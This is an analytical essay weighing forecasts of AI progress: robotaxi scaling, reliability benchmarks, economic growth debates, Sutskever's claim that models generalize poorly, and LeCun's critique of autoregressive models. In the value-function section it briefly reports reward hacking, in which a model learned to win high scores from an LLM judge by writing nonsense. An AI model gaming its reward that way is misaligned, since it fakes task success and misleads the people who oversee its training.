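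Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo has about 4,000 cars and aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To grow fivefold in 14 months, the fleet would have to double about every six months. At 20,000 cars, it would still account for fewer than one in 10,000 vehicles on American roads.

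Karpathy's complaint about economics has held up better than his complaint about numbers. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record of about 51,000 a day. But its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Those miles earn nothing but still use electricity and wear out the cars. Stumpf also lists teleoperators among what Waymo needs to expand, so the cars still rely on people out of sight, although one person helping many cars costs much less than a driver in each.

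About 12 years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and a service in 14 cities, and most of the visible growth came at the end. An observer in 2020 could easily have concluded that robotaxis were making no progress. Steady progress in nines of reliability can look like this from outside, because customers notice nothing until the system is reliable enough to use. After that, adoption is limited mainly by how fast the company can buy cars and get permission to run them.

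### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most AI benchmarks measure how hard a problem a model can solve, which is the wrong test for the march of nines. In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which measures how often models get easy things right. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

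The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model has to answer all four versions correctly in repeated attempts. The team tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% on the lenient measure, which requires only one success among several attempts. On the strictest measure they averaged 85.8%. The top score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models did far worse, and one had a gap of 80 percentage points between its lenient and strictest scores.

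In Karpathy's terms, 96% to 98%, or roughly one wrong answer in 30, is between one and two nines. The test finds weaknesses efficiently, but it exaggerates how often the best models get everyday questions wrong. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to the public, and began by collecting embarrassing examples from social media.

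The strict scores also indicate that failures cluster, contrary to the 20-step example's assumption that they are independent. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its failures were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right (four attempts at each of four versions) only 61% of the time. The actual average was 86%, so models must get most families right every time and fail repeatedly on a few. For an agent, clustering means that more long jobs succeed than the formula predicts, but a failed job is more likely to fail again on a retry. Even so, the perfect lenient scores suggest that another attempt can often succeed, provided something can tell the right answer from the wrong one.

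Errors of visual perception were the main problem, causing 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Karpathy listed four problems in October 2025, and this result best supports the one about weakness with images. The problem affects agents that have to read charts, floor plans or a crowded screen much more than agents that work through text and code.

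The exam asks single questions and gives models no tools, so it doesn't measure how reliable an agent is when it can run a program to work out an answer or check its work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects, the best agent still fails more often than it succeeds.

### Whether growth stays at 2%

Karpathy said in the interview that AGI would not change the rate of economic growth. He had looked for AI's effect in GDP figures and couldn't find it, nor could he find the effect of computers or mobile phones. The iPhone's features and users arrived over many years, and the first model, which now seems like a turning point, had no App Store. He argued that even a transformative technology spreads so gradually that its effect is averaged into the same growth curve. He sees AI as a further step in centuries of automation, and said that an intelligence explosion had already been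 under way for decades.

Patel asked Karpathy whether he meant that AI would raise economic growth or only keep it at 2%, as the internet had. Karpathy said he expected the 2% pattern to continue, while Patel thought true AGI could bring 20% growth. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% a year and in less than four years at 20%.

Patel argues that AGI differs from earlier tools because it is labor itself. Better tools make workers more productive, but the number of workers is still limited, and he says startups lack talented people more than anything else. An AI that could replace a person would, in his view, be like adding billions of people to the world. As skilled immigrants do, they would find jobs or start companies on their own. He also cites Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10% or more a year for long periods when they had many capable people and were catching up.

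Karpathy replied that computers were labor too, since they took over information processing that people used to do for a living, and growth carried on as before. He also thought Patel was assuming "God in a box", a mind that appears one day and can do everything. He expected systems that do some things, fail at others and enter the economy gradually. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% to 2% without any single magical invention, so faster growth doesn't require a sudden jump. Karpathy was suspicious of economic records from that far back but said he was willing to be convinced.

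Patel is right that gradual change and faster growth are compatible. Slow adoption spreads a technology's benefits over more years, but they still add to growth in those years. If AI took 50 years to make the economy six times larger than it would otherwise have been, annual growth would average more than 3 percentage points higher over that period. Growth would stay at 2% only if AI's total effect were no larger than that of the technologies before it, and Karpathy's argument about slow diffusion doesn't establish that. Such a small effect also fits badly with his own definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task.

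The effect of computers on productivity also isn't quite as invisible as he said. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, about double the rate of the previous two decades, and economists usually attribute much of the increase to information technology. This doesn't fully support either man's view. The effect was large enough to see, but it came decades after the first business computers, added only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and faded after about a decade.

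Patel's examples also have a weakness. Shenzhen could grow so fast because it adopted machines and methods that richer places had already developed, which an economy at the frontier can't do. Billions of AI researchers might invent things fast enough to make up for that, but then the argument depends on how quickly ideas turn into factories, houses and medical treatments.

Physical work could also hold growth down. If work that can be done from home makes up 15% of the economy, the middle of Karpathy's guess, AI might make all of it free over ten years. Assume that everyone who did it moves into other jobs where they are just as productive, and that the economy needs digital and physical work in fixed proportions. Output would then rise by about 18%, adding roughly 1.6 points to annual growth and bringing it to 3.6%. That would be the best decade in a long time for a rich country, but far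 below 20%. For growth to reach 20%, AI would also have to do the physical work or invent much better ways of doing it.

### Why the current figures cannot settle it

No rich economy is growing at anything close to 20%, and Patel didn't predict that one would be by now. He said explicitly that he was talking about a full replacement for a human worker, not "LLM coding bots". Both men therefore expect roughly normal growth until agents are much better, so another year of it is not evidence for either man's view.

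Use of the best AI is also still too concentrated to raise national output much. Karpathy's 20 million professional users of the best commercial models are well under 1% of the world's workers. If each was already three times as productive as the average worker and then doubled their output, world output would rise by less than 2%. Spread over two years, that is less than a percentage point a year, and changes in interest rates, energy prices or harvests often move growth by that much. Use is much heavier inside OpenAI, where the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

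GDP also combines spending on building AI with the benefits of using it. A new data center counts as investment in the year a company builds it, even if the models it runs never make anyone more productive. But GDP leaves out much of what people do with AI for themselves. An agent saved Karpathy a weekend of work on his video dashboard, but he wasn't selling the dashboard, so at most his subscription counted toward GDP.

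Employment figures are even easier to misread. Karpathy cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists. AI became very good at recognizing things in medical images, but the number of radiologists kept growing, because the job also involves patients and a lot of messy work around the scans. Patel suggested that when AI does 99% of a job, the person who does the last 1% becomes the bottleneck, so their pay can rise sharply, then collapse once AI can do that part too. Karpathy didn't think this was happening in radiology. But if it happens in any job, the data would show healthy employment and rising wages shortly before that job disappears.

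Karpathy suggested watching call centers, where the work is digital, the calls are short and similar, and the employee deals with only one customer and a database. He expected companies to give AI about 80% of the calls and have people handle the rest while each supervises about five AIs. He would still have waited a year or two before drawing conclusions, because he thought some companies would cut too many jobs and then rehire. Patel said there was already evidence of this at companies adopting AI. A fall in hiring can mislead too, since employers also cut jobs when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people a few years earlier.

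A better test would compare firms in the same industry that adopted agents at different times and follow their output per worker for several years. If Karpathy is right, early adopters should see steady, modest gains. If Patel is right, the gains should grow as agents take over whole jobs, and new firms with hardly any employees should start to take business from old ones.

### Organizations and the pace of change

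The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have developed the case for slow adoption in more detail than Karpathy did. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and contrasts this with treating AI as something like a separate species. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) separated the discovery of a technology's principles from the later work of making products and getting people to use them. Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. American factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but the large gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around them.

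In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could be made faster. They also cite self-driving as a case where people resist a technology that is already safer than human drivers, so insufficient reliability doesn't explain all of the delay since 2014.

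This explains slow change in hospitals and government offices better than it explains the changes in software. Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents within about a month, without needing anyone's permission. A new company can also organize itself around agents from the start, so reluctance to change protects older firms only until a competitor operates without the kind of staff they employ.

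Slow adoption matters even less for the scenario in *AI 2027*, because a lab can use its own agents for AI research without waiting for hospitals, courts or insurers. Karpathy could therefore be right about growth in 2035 even if Kokotajlo is right about an Automated Coder in 2028. Narayanan allowed for this possibility, saying that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. But he doubted that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

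Kapoor and colleagues' objection to that scenario concerns AI's ability more than its adoption. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, labs will get very fast help with experiments they already know how to score but much less help in deciding what to try, and greater reliability on the first kind of work will do little for the second.

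## Sutskever's argument that models generalize worse than people

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests, yet their economic impact lagged far behind their scores. This puzzle resembles the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. Sutskever's example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first. He thought the fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they do much worse on cases unlike those in their training.

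### From scaling back to research

Sutskever divides recent AI history into periods with approximate dates. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried out ideas. From 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled, because GPT-3 and the scaling laws had shown that bigger networks with more text and more computing power get predictably better. Companies liked scaling because they knew roughly what their money would buy, whereas research may produce nothing. He thinks the field has now returned to research, with much bigger computers.

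A scaling law relates the average penalty L for predicting the next token to the computing power C used in training:

L = A × C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, close to OpenAI's published estimate from 2020, a hundred times as much computing power cuts the penalty by about a fifth. The formula doesn't measure how much more useful the model becomes, so Sutskever can accept the law and still doubt that another hundredfold increase would transform AI.

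Text is also running short. The computing power needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a lab that increases both equally needs ten times as much text for every hundredfold increase in computing power. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the next two hundredfold increases would take 150 trillion and then 1,500 trillion, and people don't write nearly fast enough to supply that. Sutskever acknowledged that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. Labs had also begun to use more computing power for RL, but he hesitated to call this scaling and asked whether it was the most productive use of their computers.

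The results of 2026 count against reading the interview as a prediction that progress was about to stall. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, and METR's time horizons kept growing. But Sutskever had said that current methods would keep improving for a while, without saying when they would stop, and some of the gains came from new training methods and better tools, not from size alone. The results are therefore only weak evidence against his prediction that these methods will fall short of a human-like learner, mainly because that prediction is too vague to test with one year of results.

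### The two students

Sutskever explained the gap between test scores and usefulness by comparing two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. He asked Patel which would have the better career, and Patel picked the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because labs gather every competition problem ever set and generate variations on them.

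Sutskever also suggested how labs end up drilling their models. Labs pretrain on all the text they can get, so they don't have to choose the data. For RL, somebody has to decide which tasks to train on, and he had heard that every company has a team producing them. He thought these teams take inspiration from the published tests, perhaps without meaning to, because they want good scores on release day. Patel liked the idea that the researchers are the real reward hackers.

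This explains convincingly why a high score can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that models generalize badly. The second student must be talented, because 100 hours of practice can't account for the result, but the first may be just as talented, and we can't tell from the competition scores. Patel also asked what corresponds to the second student's preparation before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

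### How little practice people need

The comparison with human learning is more substantial. Suppose a child hears or reads 20,000 words a day. By the age of 15 that adds up to about 110 million words, or some 150 million tokens, and Llama 3 trained on 100,000 times as many. Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. (Children also learn from what they see and touch, which LeCun considers far more important than text.)

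Evolution might explain the difference if it gave people much of their training in advance. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. He is fairly sure that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours therefore starts with a big advantage. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn them anyway. He concludes that people may simply have a better learning method.

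That inference has gaps. Mathematics may draw on abilities that evolved for language, navigation or planning. Many people also learn it slowly and badly despite years of lessons, which is odd if human learning is as robust as he says. And labs today train models on far more text than a person encounters, but that doesn't show how much text a model needs, because labs have had no strong reason to find out while text was plentiful.

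### What a value function adds

Sutskever suggested that part of what people have is a good value function, which in RL is an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. If V(s) is the expected final reward from situation s, the training signal for a single step is

V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

A chess player who loses a rook and drops from a 60% to a 20% chance of winning gets a signal of −0.4 for that move without having to finish the game. Sutskever gave a similar example from mathematics or programming. If a model abandons an approach after a thousand steps, a value function could immediately discourage the choice that led there, long before there was a solution to grade.

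This resembles the step-by-step marking that Karpathy warned about, in which a model learned to get high scores from an LLM judge by writing nonsense. A value function is harder to exploit because it learns to predict actual results. Over a whole game, the signals add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, so a bad estimate halfway through can cause the wrong move to be penalized but can't make a loss score as a win.

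Citing the DeepSeek-R1 paper, Patel said there are so many possible paths through a problem that a model may struggle to learn how promising a half-finished attempt is. Sutskever said this objection showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expected labs to use value functions, if they weren't doing so already.

Sutskever said that a value function makes RL more efficient, but that a lab could get the same results without one, only more slowly. He is impressed by how reliable people's value functions are. A learner driver can sense immediately that the driving is going badly, without a teacher scoring every turn of the wheel. He linked this ability to emotion, citing a man he had read about who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

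One medical case recalled from memory is weak evidence, and Sutskever offered it only as a suggestion. A bigger problem is that a value function helps in unfamiliar situations only if its estimates are still good there, which requires the same ability to generalize that he set out to explain.

### Five to twenty years

Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or about 2030 to 2045, for a system that learns as well as a person. If the wait is long, he said, SSI might change its plan of going straight to superintelligence without selling products first. On its website, SSI describes superintelligence as "within reach".

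The early end of Sutskever's range overlaps with forecasts that most people would call short, including some of the medians published with *AI 2027*, although those were for a superhuman coder, which is narrower than a machine that can learn any job. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 debate between two other forecasters, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, before Sutskever's range begins. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, well inside the range. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

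Although Sutskever doubts current methods, he expects much larger consequences from AI than Karpathy does. Copies of a human-like learner could take different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. Patel pointed out that this would in effect produce a superintelligence even if the AI never improved its own software. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible for some time after that, with the speed depending on each country's rules.

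### A method nobody outside has seen

When Patel asked how a lab could train models to learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He believes it is possible because people do it, though he allowed that human neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make it harder. Outsiders have his observations of 2025 models and his argument from human learning, but they can't test the principle that is supposed to connect the two.

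Sutskever also benefits if investors believe the claim, because if scaling were enough, they would have little reason to back a company with much less computing power than OpenAI. Meta offered to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever refused, which is some evidence that he believes the claim, although his cofounder Daniel Gross left for Meta. But sincere researchers often back wrong ideas. He told Patel that a "top-down belief" in how AI ought to work sustains him when experiments contradict him, since the cause may only be a bug. That attitude helped researchers persist with deep learning through its early failures, but it could also keep them working on a bad idea for years.

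His public statements about SSI's progress have varied in confidence. In July 2025 he wrote in SSI's *Updates* (2025) that the company had the computing power and the team, and that "we know what to do". Four months later he told Patel that he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right. In July 2026 he was more confident again, saying in NVIDIA's (2026) announcement of its investment in SSI that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The deal gives SSI about ten times as much computing power.

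Buying ten times the computing power is consistent with Sutskever's earlier argument that a lab can test a new idea with relatively little, because he always accepted that building the best possible system takes much more. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that he helped create in 2012, needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, used more than 64. NVIDIA invested after a rare look at SSI's research, which is mildly encouraging, but NVIDIA also sells the chips that SSI will now use.

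By July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an investor's claim that a first model would appear within days. The rumored model would update its weights while reading a document, a form of continual learning. No launch followed. In mid-November, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that SSI had published no model, paper or demonstration in 29 months, and gave it a 5% chance of doing so by the end of the year. SSI had promised its investors this silence, so it isn't evidence of failure, but it does mean that the evidence for Sutskever's claim has to come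 from models built by others.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The hardest results for Sutskever to explain came from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is extremely hard for any computer. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct.

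No model could have memorized these proofs, because they didn't exist. The proofs also don't fit the picture of a student who has drilled for competitions and can do little else. In 2025 the best models were winning gold medals in contests for teenagers, where the problems take hours and have known solutions. Within about a year and a half, models had settled questions that generations of mathematicians had failed to answer. Sutskever would surely have said that a person who made that move from contests to research had "it".

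One reason to hesitate is that a proof checker partly makes up for poor judgment. If a model finds a valid proof of some intermediate step once in 10,000 attempts, a lab with a checker can run the attempts and keep the one that passes. Without a checker, somebody has to read 10,000 plausible arguments. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work by one agent. But search can't be the whole explanation, since the number of possible proofs is far too large to try at random, and the model needs good judgment to propose anything that succeeds even once in 10,000 attempts. People also spent far more than a century of combined effort on the Riemann hypothesis without proving it.

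The other reason is that Sutskever's claim is about how much practice a learner needs, not how good it eventually becomes. Models have read more mathematics than any person could in many lifetimes. In the interview, Patel took it as obvious that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, and asked whether they were also better at learning. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't answer that question, but it makes the answer less important for anyone who mainly wants to know what AI will be able to do, because a slow learner that can practice for a million hours may still overtake a quick one.

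Success in mathematics also hasn't carried over evenly to other work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The uneven scores suggest that what a lab trains for still matters, as Sutskever would expect. But the differences are small, and a model near the top in both subjects doesn't look like a narrow specialist. The easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are better evidence for him, because models keep miscounting coffee mugs, a mistake that a 15-year-old who had mastered research mathematics would not keep making.

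### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet, who left Google in November 2024, designed a series of tests of the ability Sutskever thinks models lack. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he published the first ARC test to measure it. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing everyone into LLMs. Sutskever has similarly complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved about three-quarters of the first ARC test. In August 2025 Chollet said that he had shortened his timeline for AGI from about ten years to about five, which puts it at about 2030, when Sutskever's range begins. He said he changed his forecast because models had started to adapt to problems they had not seen before.

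ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into a small interactive world without giving it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the foundation that runs the tests doesn't regard a solution found by brute force as very intelligent.

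Scores rose very fast in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. The foundation used its Standard harness for that run, which is software that connects the model to the games and lets it keep whatever notes it chooses. The foundation recorded 99.9% with a different harness, called a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes. The results of the foundation's annual contest came out in December. A newer OpenAI model also got a perfect score that month, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

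| Test | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24.03% | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2026 (Fields Model) | 91.25% | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner, 2026 (Tufa Labs) | 72.56% | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | EconoTimes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter | 100% | Faisal |

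Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to OpenAI's adapter and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publishing. The 37-point difference between the two setups is a good reason not to quote 99.9% by itself. But the title goes too far, because even with the foundation's own harness, Astra got almost two-thirds of the way through a test that comes with no instructions, and a general-purpose adapter can't supply rules that nobody has given it.

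Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. How Astra played matters more than which score to use. In one game it wrote itself a compact description of the level, including the lengths of the moving parts, and worked out which control did what. Sutskever said models were bad at quickly learning how an unfamiliar world works, but in small worlds with exact rules, the best model no longer generalizes "dramatically worse than people."

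Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, was impressed too, but expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The contest results give his caution some support. The winning entries run offline and come from teams that prepared for these particular tests, so good preparation for one family of puzzles evidently helps a lot, even when every puzzle is new. Sutskever's first student could succeed in the same way. An ARC world also follows fixed rules and gives clear evidence of success, whereas Sutskever's eager 15-year-old, training as a doctor, would have to learn from patients who describe their symptoms badly and may never return to say whether the treatment worked.

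## LeCun's argument against language models

LeCun finds that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as the largest language models, counting what children see as well as what they hear, whereas Sutskever thinks people learn from much less data than models need. LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what a mind needs to know. He also argues that an LLM's mistakes accumulate, that predicting words doesn't prepare a system for the physical world, and that LLMs act without predicting the results. The arguments are independent, and some have held up much better than others.

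### Errors that pile up

In 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter that long answers from an LLM are bound to go wrong. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page whose title means "autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes", reproduces the thread. (An autoregressive model writes each token on the basis of the tokens before it.) Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

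P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001 and n is 1,000, P is about 37%. At 10,000 tokens, it is about one in 22,000. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate it, and halving e only doubles the length at which an answer becomes equally unreliable. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide on which he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

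The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun acknowledged to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that independence was "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

A model's ability to correct its mistakes matters even more. If a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then corrects it to 56, the final answer is right, so by LeCun's own definition the wrong number never took it outside the set of correct answers. Only mistakes that the model fails to correct count toward e, and their probability needn't be the same at every token. The general formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), which falls toward zero as n grows only if the risks add up without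 limit. If the risk started at 0.1% and shrank by a hundredth of its value with each token, the risks would never add up to more than 0.1, and about 90% of answers would be right however long they became. Those numbers are invented, but they show that long answers can usually be right even if every token carries some risk of error.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real models don't follow the formula, partly because few tokens are decisive. They cite a study in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. Grammar and the nearby words largely determine the rest. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 carry the 0.1% risk, the answer stays correct 91% of the time. But a constant share of decisive tokens only slows the decay, and a 10,000-token answer stays correct 41% of the time. For this to prevent exponential decay,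 the number of decisive tokens has to grow more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis and haven't fitted it to data.

Dependence between errors can also increase their number, because a mistake stays in the context window and later text may build on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple formula. If the risk of a mistake starts at 0.1% per step and each mistake adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk at every later step, the expected number of mistakes in 1,000 steps is 1.7, compared with 1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), errors tend to stay local in code, where most lines depend on a few others, while one early error can spoil a whole poem.

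Reasoning models, which LLM developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, largely settled the argument in practice. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* had already argued that LeCun was wrong simply because "inner monologue works". The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 tokens per competition problem, nearly twice as many as the first version, and got more problems right. If the error rate e were constant, it should have got fewer right. For even half of its 23,000-token answers to be correct, e would have to be about one in 33,000.

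LeCun's distinction between pure LLMs and systems that choose among many answers doesn't help his argument here, because a reasoning model that writes one long answer still produces one token at a time. In his 2023 thread, he said a solution would require non-autoregressive LLMs, but more training has helped a great deal without that change. The weakness hasn't disappeared, though. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early mistakes as a structural problem, because a model can't take back what it has written, and proposes a way to correct whole segments.

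Length matters much less when a computer can check the work. At one uncorrected error per million lines, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have contained about 17 errors, and Lean would have rejected it. But a model doesn't need to get every line right on its first try if a checker shows which lines to fix.

### What a child has seen

LeCun has given several versions of his comparison between a child and an LLM. In the one he gave Fridman in 2024, an LLM trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received 1,150 terabytes of visual data, nearly 60 times as much as the LLM's text.

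The latest version appears in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. LeCun raises the amount of text to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. He lowers the optic nerve's rate to 2 megabytes a second, which brings the child's total to 115 terabytes. He rounds both totals to about 100. In another version, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the nerve carries one megabyte a second and the child takes in 58 terabytes, which LeCun also rounds to 100.

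LeCun's arithmetic is correct apart from some generous rounding, but his inputs have changed a lot. His earlier figures implied that a child takes in nearly sixty times as much data as a language model is trained on. His newer ones imply less than twice as much, mainly because he cut his estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries by a factor of ten. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, so his conclusion can't depend much on these numbers.

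Fridman replied that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text holds more useful information than a byte of vision. Both vision and text can be repetitive, so byte counts don't show which one provides more useful information. By LeCun's latest figure, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing from it. That is as much data as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or 16 times all the words a child might hear by the age of 15. If a well-trained model learns about 3 bits from each token of text, as Ord estimated, then only an eighth of the 24 bits that LeCun counts per token is new information.

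People who are blind from birth also pose a problem for the comparison, since they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else without any of those 115 terabytes. LeCun told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision. That may partly explain their intelligence, but it also means that no particular stream of sensory data is essential.

LeCun's better argument is that people don't write down what everyone already knows, so most of what babies learn about the world isn't in any text. Fridman answered that text contains it indirectly. If somebody made fun of him for knocking over a cup, the joke would imply that cups fall, and a trillion jokes might add up to a fair amount of physics. LeCun agreed that some facts can be learned this way, such as that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but he doubted that this would be enough.

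His conclusion may also matter less than it used to, even if it is true, because developers no longer train their best models on text alone. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the ways of adding vision to an LLM as "basically hacks", partly because nobody had trained those systems on video. *Humanity's First Exam* gives his criticism some support, since nearly three-quarters of the errors it reports came from misreading a picture.

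### The object on the table

LeCun illustrated his argument in an earlier conversation with Fridman in early 2022 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*). If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves with it. He believed no text in the world explained this, and said a machine trained on text would therefore never learn it, even if it were as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

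Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations. GPT-4 could also take images as input, so it isn't a perfectly clean test of learning from text. But LeCun had claimed that no amount of scaling would be enough, and models succeeded after about one more generation.

LeCun was probably wrong to assume that a model can learn a fact only from a sentence that states it. Many stories include waiters carrying trays, or people who bump into tables and spill the drinks. A network that predicts the next word in millions of such scenes makes fewer mistakes if it has learned what happens to objects resting on other objects. This supports Fridman's point about jokes.

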